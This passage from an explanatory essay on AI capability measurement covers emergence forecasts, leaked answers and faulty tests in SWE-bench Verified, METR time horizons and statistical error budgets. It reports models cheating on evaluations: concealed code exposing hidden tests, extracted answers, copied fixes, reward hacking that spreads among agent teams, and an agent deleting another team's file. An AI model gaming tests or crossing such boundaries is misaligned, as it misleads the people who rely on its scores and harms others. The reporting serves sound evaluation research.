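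Abrupt gains also occur within a single training run. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models of 4 and 14 billion parameters trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. After a long plateau, the share of fully correct solutions rose suddenly on programming puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls. Full correctness is an all-or-nothing metric, so it may have hidden partial progress during the plateau. But if trainers also use such a metric as the reward, it can cause a real jump, because the model gets no reward to learn from until it first succeeds.

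### Forecasting a jump

A steep jump need not be a surprise if researchers can predict it from weaker models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 existing models instead of training their own. They combined standard benchmark scores into a few measures of general ability, then used these to fit S-shaped curves to tasks that others had called emergent. Curves fitted to weak models predicted the scores of stronger ones on several of these tasks. The team also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. It is easier to find a method that works when the test models already exist, so the team preregistered its curves and committed to checking them against future models.

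Another method is to finetune weaker models, which means training them further on a particular task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that this makes the ability appear in less capable models. By varying the amount of finetuning data, the researchers could estimate how capable a future model would have to be to do the task without finetuning.

The strictest test of such forecasts comes from very small models. Howe (*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, 2026) studied how two-layer networks learn to continue repeated patterns. After seeing A followed by B, these networks learn to predict B the next time A appears. An internal component that tracks the previous token develops first. In 30 training runs that differed only in their random seed, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after this component had formed. A forecast based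 on the training loss ranked the runs as well as one based on the component, but gave only about 50 steps' notice.

Howe then fixed a forecasting rule and recorded it publicly before training new networks. For each network, the rule gave a 300-step range in which the ability should appear. It appeared within that range in 10 of 10 runs with a changed network and training text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. Howe also tested the rule on networks that could not acquire the ability, and there were no false alarms.

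The rule failed in harder tests. In a language where tracking the previous token was useful for other reasons, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. A combined rule, which also required early signs of the ability in the network's behaviour, gave no false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which sets how much a network changes at each step, more than doubled the delay between the warning and the ability. Howe therefore switched to a proportional rule, which correctly predicted all five new runs. But for a warning at step 5,500, its predicted range covered about 1,400 steps instead of 300, so the prediction was easier to satisfy.

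The study has one author and covers one ability in tiny networks. It also depended on knowing which internal component comes first, which nobody knows yet for most abilities that worry safety researchers. But it tested its forecasts better than most work on emergence has, because it counted false alarms and recorded its rules in advance.

### What a claimed jump should come with

Anyone who announces a sudden gain should report it under several metrics. For a long answer, these could include exact match, partial credit and the probability of the correct answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also advises researchers to separate easy tasks from hard ones, vary the prompts and look for internal signs of progress before the jump. If the jump appears only under exact match, those announcing it should call it a gain in reliability, which may still be important, and should not suggest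 that the model suddenly acquired a new ability.

The announcement should also include results from models of intermediate size, or from checkpoints, the versions saved during training. Comparing last year's model with this year's gives only two points, which isn't enough to distinguish a jump from steady progress. A laboratory that trained only one large model can still test its checkpoints, using the same prompts and computing budget for each. If it has the money, it should also train several smaller models with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.

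Finally, someone should record a forecast before the test. In February 2025, for example, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and agents with little elicitation would score 54%. They had first tried six forecasting methods on the past scores of 38 models, and they warned that their forecast might be too low because it ignored recent gains from using more computation per answer. Others can check this forecast because it gives a benchmark, a date and a level of elicitation. It would be more useful with a range, so that readers could tell how far from 87% a score must be to count as a surprise. A score far above the range would still need checking for leaked answers.

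## SWE-bench Verified: leaked answers and faulty tests in a leading coding benchmark

The forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026 was a little too high; the best published score in February 2026 was 80.9%. That month OpenAI, which had released this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other laboratories to do the same. Its staff had found that some tests rejected correct answers, which makes models look weaker than they are. They had also found signs that models had seen some of the answers in training, which inflates scores.

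### How the benchmark grades a patch

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or feature request that the project's developers have since resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code.

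The benchmark then grades the patch with hidden tests from the developers' own fix. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check whether the patch has broken anything else. A model solves the task only if its patch passes every test. This grading is automatic and takes little effort, but developers write such tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that works equally well may fail them.

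The original SWE-bench of 2023 had 2,294 tasks, many of them faulty. In one, the hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of those screened, and chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

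OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench tasks and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase did not come only from selecting easier tasks.

### The headline score for coding

Laboratories soon included their benchmark scores in release announcements. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that vendors put the scores in sales presentations and that companies began to use external benchmark scores routinely when choosing a model. The best score reached 74.9% about a year after the benchmark's release and 80.9% six months later.

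Some of the rise came from better scaffolds. GPT-4 had scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on an easier subset of the original benchmark, depending on the scaffold. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the research group Epoch AI's own runs of the benchmark, reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after the group upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits.

### What the audit found

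By then progress had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

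| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentions |
| Tests check for things the task did not ask for | 18.8% | The issue describes one bug and the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, so it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, but o3 solved those consistently, so tests that reject correct answers must be rarer among them. Even so, 16.4% is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate. If all 82 tasks were impossible and the rest were sound, a model that had not seen the leaked answers could score at most 83.6%. A score of 80.9% would then be close to the maximum, and the slowdown would be poor evidence that models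 had stopped improving.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how such hidden requirements affected agents on another coding benchmark. Agents failed in 80.6% of runs where the tests depended on a name the task did not state, compared with 48.4% for similar work without an unstated name. Removing the affected tests changed the models' scores but not their ranking.

Tests can also be too weak. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) identified a flaw in how the benchmark validates patches, which let some wrong ones pass. According to the summary in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were wrong for this reason. At that rate, a system that scored 70% would have solved about 65% of the issues.

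A patch that works may still not be good enough for the project. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to accept them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so a rejection is weak evidence against a single patch. METR adjusted for this by scoring the AI patches relative to the human ones, and still concluded that many patches that pass the benchmark's tests would not be accepted.

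### Models that remembered the fix

OpenAI first suspected leaked answers when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a popular framework for building websites, and its tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks had accidentally served the same purpose as impossible tasks planted to catch cheating. If GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, this added about six percentage points to its score.

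OpenAI then had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the reference solution and up to 15 turns to get each model to reproduce it. In cases of strong contamination, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced fixes or other details for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini recited the description and the fix, including the line numbers. A good programmer might have guessed the fix, which was only a few characters long, but not the line numbers. OpenAI published several such examples but no overall rate, so the probe shows that answers leaked but not how much the leaks raised scores.

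*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) had earlier tested for the leak by giving ten models the text of each issue and the name of the project, but no code, and asking which file needed changing. The best model, o3, was right for 76% of the tasks. Some issues mention the file. Among those that don't, o3 was right for 70% of issues in SWE-bench Verified, 50% of newer issues from the same projects and 47% of issues from other popular projects. Knowing a project well would help with its newer issues too, so the fall from 70% to 50% suggests that o3 remembered particular tasks.

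In another experiment, the team showed models the lines of code just before each change and asked them to continue. The continuation exactly matched at least one changed passage in 12% to 32% of tasks, depending on the model. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each issue to a model piece by piece while human experts watched for details that the model could not have got from the prompt. Every model they tried produced parts of the actual patch or its tests in more than 18% of tasks.

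Some answers were in the test environment. Programmers track changes with git, a program that stores a project's history alongside the code. If the copy given to a model includes history from after the date of the issue, the model can look up the developers' fix. Epoch AI therefore deletes that later history and blocks internet access.

### Detecting contamination

Comparing a model's patch with the reference solution can be a misleading test of memorization. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that a model may work out a nearly identical fix from the issue, or remember the fix and write it differently. Overlap is more informative when the model has too little information to derive the answer. Liang and colleagues removed whole functions from a file and asked models to rewrite them without a specification. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences Claude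 4 Opus wrote matched the reference, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) has a model solve the same task in several separate sessions and measures how much its answers vary, since a remembered answer should vary less. It tested only nine tasks, and it used a setting that suppresses random variation whether or not the model remembers the answer.

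Benchmark designers can also put a canary, a unique random string, in their files. Model developers can then filter any document containing it from their training data, and a model that can complete the string was almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. The filter doesn't catch copies without the canary, such as the original GitHub pages for SWE-bench's issues and fixes, which were online before the benchmark existed. A model that can't complete the string may still have been trained on a file containing it, because models don't memorize all their training data.

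Testing a model on tasks created after its training data ended avoids the problem of proving what it remembers, because it cannot have trained on them. But newer tasks may be harder. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of 110 later tasks from another collection, and these figures alone don't show how much of the gap comes from leaked answers. Developers also don't always publish the date their training data ends, and later models may have trained on tasks that were new to earlier ones.

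In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues disguised the original tasks by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code, and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did.

| Model | Original tasks | Issue reworded | Names changed | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
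| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Rewording the issue made almost no difference, so a check that only rewords issues could miss contamination entirely. Changing the names had a much larger effect. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37, though it produced the same patch.

A programmer who knows Django would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it, so some of these losses reflect legitimate knowledge of the projects. As a control, the team disguised the 110 later tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. A loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could have hidden.

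The cleanest comparison uses newly written tasks that match the old ones in difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this with GSM1k, a set of new school arithmetic problems modelled on the widely used GSM8K. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models' scores hardly changed. Matching difficulty is much harder for software tasks. Liang and colleagues took their newer issues from the same projects as the old ones, but nobody can be sure they were equally difficult.

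### The size of the correction

Finding contamination does not show that a model lacks an ability, just as a student who has seen some of the exam questions may still know the subject. *ProgramBench Vetted*, an article from Vetto, a company that builds coding tests, makes the related point that a model that has read a program in training cannot necessarily reconstruct it from memory. Judging the ability requires knowing how much of the score remains after correcting for contamination.

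Wu and colleagues estimated contamination in two steps. They first tested whether a model had trained on a project by giving it the beginnings of code snippets that recur in that project but are rare elsewhere, and seeing whether it completed them exactly. Then they checked whether the developers' fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. If both were true, they counted the task as contaminated. They had validated the method on three open models with known training data.

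For most of the leading models, 174 of the 500 tasks remained. The ten best entries on the leaderboard as of October 2025 scored 4 to 8 points lower on these clean tasks than on the full set. Part of that drop is due to harder tasks rather than leaks, since 15% of the clean tasks would take a developer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the full set. The last column below corrects for this by weighting the clean results to match the full set's mix of difficulty.

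| Leaderboard entry | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks | Clean tasks, original mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |

Weighted this way, the correction is about 1 to 5 points for all ten entries, with a statistical error of roughly 3 points. Wu and colleagues emphasise larger losses, of more than 20% of the original score, on tasks that take one to four hours. But there were only 42 such tasks, and at most 25 were clean, so one more success would have raised a clean score by at least four points. They also found that the overall loss fell from 42.5% of the score for models in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025. Removing the contaminated tasks leaves most of a recent coding score in place, unlike in the BICEP2 case,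 where no clear signal remained after the dust was subtracted.

The correction may be too small. A task counted as clean if the fix had disappeared from the code by the cutoff date, but a model could still have read the fix in an older copy, a discussion or, as GPT-5.2 apparently did, the release notes. The three models in the table scored 6 to 11 points lower on Chen and colleagues' disguised tasks, but this drop probably overstates the inflation because disguising the tasks also removes the benefit of ordinary familiarity with the projects. The inflation for recent models probably lies between these estimates.

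OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work. This conclusion is reasonable for the last few percentage points, where leaked answers and faulty tests can affect scores more than any difference between two models. It would be a mistake to apply it to the whole rise from 33% to 81%, which is several times larger than any of the corrections for these problems.

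### The successors

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and had shown fewer signs of contamination. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a second review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole benchmark was broken.

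If those tasks had all been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70% without cheating. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them. Some had tests that accepted incomplete fixes, a flaw the two reviews found in 4% and 9% of the benchmark. Models could have passed others by recalling the solution, guessing correctly or copying. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

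Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged signs of memorisation in footnotes to their own scores but still publish the scores. He also objects that OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual tasks after either audit, so outsiders cannot recalculate a model's score using only the sound tasks. He proposes publishing every score with an audit trail that includes the checks for leaks and a second score on the cleaner tasks.

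No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Verified. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, and must write new code that behaves the same way. The tests check behaviour, so the agent doesn't have to guess function names. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built from private company code, which models are unlikely to have seen. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on it in September 2026 with 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so that figure could easily be off by ten points or more, and it may be lower than scores on SWE-bench Verified partly because the tasks are harder.

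AI laboratories also report results on their own benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's announcement did not describe the tasks or how they were vetted, so outsiders cannot check them for the faults OpenAI found in the two public benchmarks.

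## METR's time horizons and an error budget for a capability score

A score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE means little to anyone who has not seen the tasks. METR, the research group that had maintainers review AI-written patches, instead measures ability by the length of task, in working hours, at which a model succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon). METR introduced the measure in a March 2025 paper. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the resulting chart with convincing many people that AI is advancing exponentially. Hours are easier to understand than percentages but harder to measure, because METR has to test people as well as models.

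### From success rates to hours

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or failure, regardless of how long the agent took.

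METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α÷β) minutes.

A hypothetical model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a 50% time horizon of 2⁷ = 128 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes. Near the 50% mark, each doubling of task length lowers its chance of success by about 15 percentage points, so a grading error that raised its success rate by that much would double its time horizon.

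A model with a two-hour time horizon can have a success rate far from 50% on individual two-hour tasks. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR reports that on tasks of similar length it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Six runs of one task therefore give much less information than one run of each of six tasks.

### From 59 minutes to a working week

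The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the leading model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

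But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of long tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a length where METR has little or no data, and a few results can move that crossing a long way. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

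METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer tasks, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. However, the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the longest horizons depend on the least certain timings.

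### Tasks, timings and the shape of the curve

The choice of tasks alone can move an estimate by half. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises yearly growth from tenfold to seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

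Both sets consist of self-contained software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear criteria for success, and most work isn't like that. METR rated the tasks in its original paper for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and argues that this should have been the main result. That result would have been a better guide to ordinary jobs in 2025, but models have improved a lot since. The November update also included a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, at "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

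Faisal also reports a comparison by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal company data on tasks from real work. At 80% reliability, Naam estimated time horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as long. A gap that large is mostly a question of validity, since METR may have measured its own tasks correctly, but the result doesn't apply to every kind of work.

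The human timings are another source of error. METR typically has about four human attempts per task, and it used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid timing. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, forum author ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the timings were wrong in the same direction by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

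The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these variations. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon doubles and the ratio between two models stays the same, just as OPERA's results agreed from year to year despite the loose cable. The trend is therefore better established than any single point on it. However, the error would not cancel if, for example, METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

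The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's time horizon could therefore go from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's did. They do not dispute the exponential growth in time horizons.

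Sometimes there are too few tasks at a given length. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, which suggests a horizon above one hour. But it solved none of the tasks that take two to four hours, which lowered the horizon estimated from the fitted curve to 59 minutes.

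The choice of scaffold seems to have had little effect on METR's results. According to a comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the group also tried the coding companies' own scaffolds and found no significant difference. Scaffolds can matter more on other kinds of task. In *HEPTABENCH*, Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026) gave models eight symbolic calculations from particle physics. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 8% of its trials with ordinary coding tools and in 79% with specialised ones, while GPT-5.5 succeeded every time without the specialised tools. Token budgets can matter as much, as in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

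Finally, the analysts can make mistakes. METR fixed a curve-fitting error in March 2026, and the correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to 4o4 AI's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

### Whether a run that cheats is a failure

METR found a larger error than any of these in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than it had caught any other public model run in the same scaffold. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs where Sol cheated.

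| Treatment of runs that cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | |

The last estimate is about 24 times the first, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

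Each rule has its own bias. Nobody knows whether Sol could have done the tasks honestly, but counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that Sol could not, and counting the run as a success assumes that Sol could. Leaving the runs out removes the data METR most needed, because Sol had cheated on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. A better remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again.

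METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. This judgement is sensible, but it relies partly on the trend, so Sol's result cannot then be used to test the trend.

Cheating also inflates ordinary benchmark scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study by the company Dreadnode of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Stern instructions, including a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after being told not to, but each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions, so chance may explain some of those cases.

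That is far more cheating than Hamin and Edelman found on public benchmarks in their review for NIST, the US standards agency. Their automated search could miss cases, while Dreadnode audited every run individually. A low rate may only mean that the search wasn't thorough. AISI likewise treats the rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds.

AISI's rates also show how easily a ranking can go beyond what the data support. AISI found attempted cheating in 67 of 475 cybersecurity runs by GPT-5.4, 60 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 54 by GPT-5.5, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The headline named GPT-5.4 as the worst, but the difference between 67 and 54 is only about 1.3 sigma, even if every run was independent.

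Other differences between models are too large to be flukes. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rate among 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1% is much too close to Astra's to rank the two on 25 scenarios.

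If two models with Gray Swan rates as different as 0.8% and 62.8% get the same raw score on a benchmark, an evaluator has good reason to check the runs of the model with the higher rate first. But subtracting that rate from the score would be wrong, because some of Gray Swan's scenarios involve crossing a boundary rather than deceiving a grader, and another benchmark will offer different opportunities to cheat.

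### When agents copy each other

The usual formulas for statistical error assume that runs do not influence each other. This may be false when agents work in teams, as they increasingly do. Vaid (2026) tested this assumption in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it.

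When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Over the next rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

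The effect depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied a cheat. None of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the networks. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

The consequence for error bars can be severe. If the outcomes of any two runs in a group of m have a correlation of r, then:

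effective number of runs = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 256 agents and a correlation of just 0.1, the effective number of independent agents is about 10. A measured cheating rate of 30% would then have a statistical error of about 15 points, compared with 3 under the usual formula, which assumes the agents are independent. An evaluator who tests agents in teams should therefore run many separate teams and use the number of teams as the sample size. METR's six runs per task are separate, so copying cannot link their results. But its tasks come in families whose results tend to be correlated, so METR gives large families less weight.

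### A worked budget for a 12-point rise

Physicists would put such errors in a table like the one for the muon experiment. The following example does this for a benchmark score, with invented numbers. A laboratory's old model solved 62% of 500 tasks and its new one solves 74%. If each result has only the statistical error from 500 independent tasks, the error of the difference is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 500) = 0.029, or 2.9 points

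The 12-point rise is then 4.1 sigma, which chance alone would produce about once in 50,000 tries. Suppose the evaluators also estimate how far other errors could have moved the difference.

| Source of error | Uncertainty in the rise (points) |
|---|---|
| Limited number of tasks | 2.9 |
| Contamination | 5 |
| Elicitation | 6 |
| Grading | 3 |
| Total, √(2.9² + 5² + 6² + 3²) | 8.9 |

The same rise is now only 1.35 sigma. Even with no real improvement, errors of this size would produce such a result about once in 11 tries. Using 2,000 tasks would halve the statistical error but raise the significance only to 1.41 sigma. The muon team's largest remaining error, by contrast, was statistical.

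The entry for contamination is not quite right, however. An uncertainty of ±5 points treats leaked answers as equally likely to have raised or lowered the new model's score, and leaks almost always raise it. Suppose the answers became public after the old model's training ended, and an audit shows that they added between 0 and 10 points to the new score, with every value in between equally likely. The best estimate is then 5 points, and the standard deviation is 10 ÷ √12 = 2.9 points. The evaluators should subtract the 5 points and enter only the 2.9 as an uncertainty:

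corrected rise = 12 − 5 = 7 points
uncertainty = √(2.9² + 2.9² + 6² + 3²) = 7.9 points

This leaves 0.9 sigma. The total uncertainty is smaller, but the evidence for an improvement is weaker because the first version did not correct for a known bias. If both models had seen the same leaked answers, much of the bias would cancel, so the correction would be smaller.

Elicitation errors can make the measured rise too large or too small, so the evaluators should run both models in several scaffolds and with several budgets. If that reduced the elicitation error to 3 points, and new unpublished tasks showed that leaks had added 2 ± 1 points, the corrected rise would be 10 ± 5.2 points, or 1.9 sigma. That would still be inconclusive, but these checks would improve the estimate far more than another 1,500 tasks would.

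The first table treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks. When both models take the same 500, only the tasks on which their results differ contribute to the gap between their scores. If the new model solves 100 that the old one failed and fails 40 that the old one solved, the statistical error is √(140 − 60² ÷ 500) ÷ 500, or 2.3 points. Adding squares assumes that the errors are independent. Some are not, which can make the total error larger and the claim weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that remembered the developers' fix could pass tests that wrongly rejected other correct answers, so leaks and faulty grading raised its score together. If two errors always move together, evaluators should add them directly, which gives 8 points instead of 5.8 for errors of 5 and 3.

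The invented entries also show the method's weakness, since someone has to choose the 6 points for elicitation and a laboratory could choose 2 instead. But once the figure is in the table, anyone can dispute it and recalculate the result with their own.

### What evaluators already report

METR publishes a confidence interval with its estimates, which it calculates by resampling its task families and runs. The interval covers chance in the choice of tasks, but not errors in the human timings or undetected cheating. METR has reported several other effects separately, such as how much the new tasks changed its estimates and how the result varies across three ways of counting Sol's cheating. These are many of the entries an error budget would need, but they come from different dates and models. Reviewers also check suspicious runs by hand before METR publishes a result, and AISI does the same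 for its published capability results.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing every time horizon with the whole curve of success against task length and a plot of how difficulty depends on human time. Readers could then see whether a jump falls in the flat region, or whether the curve crosses 50% where there are hardly any tasks.

Menzo and colleagues, who are physicists, ask for a fuller record in which evaluators state six things and can change each one separately: the task, the material supplied with it, the model, the program that runs the model, any specialised tools and the service that provides access to the model. They also report how much results vary between repeated trials, since an average of 50% may come from a model that always gets half the credit or from one that succeeds completely in half its trials. Their software saves each agent's actions, its output and the evidence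 behind its score, so evaluators can correct old scores without running the models again if a grader turns out to be faulty.

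## Claude Mythos and software vulnerabilities: elicitation and restricted access

In April 2026, Anthropic announced results for Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it gave only to selected organisations. Saving every run lets others recheck an evaluation score later, but outsiders could not recheck these results that way because most of the evidence consisted of unfixed security flaws in widely used software.

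### What Anthropic claimed and what it published

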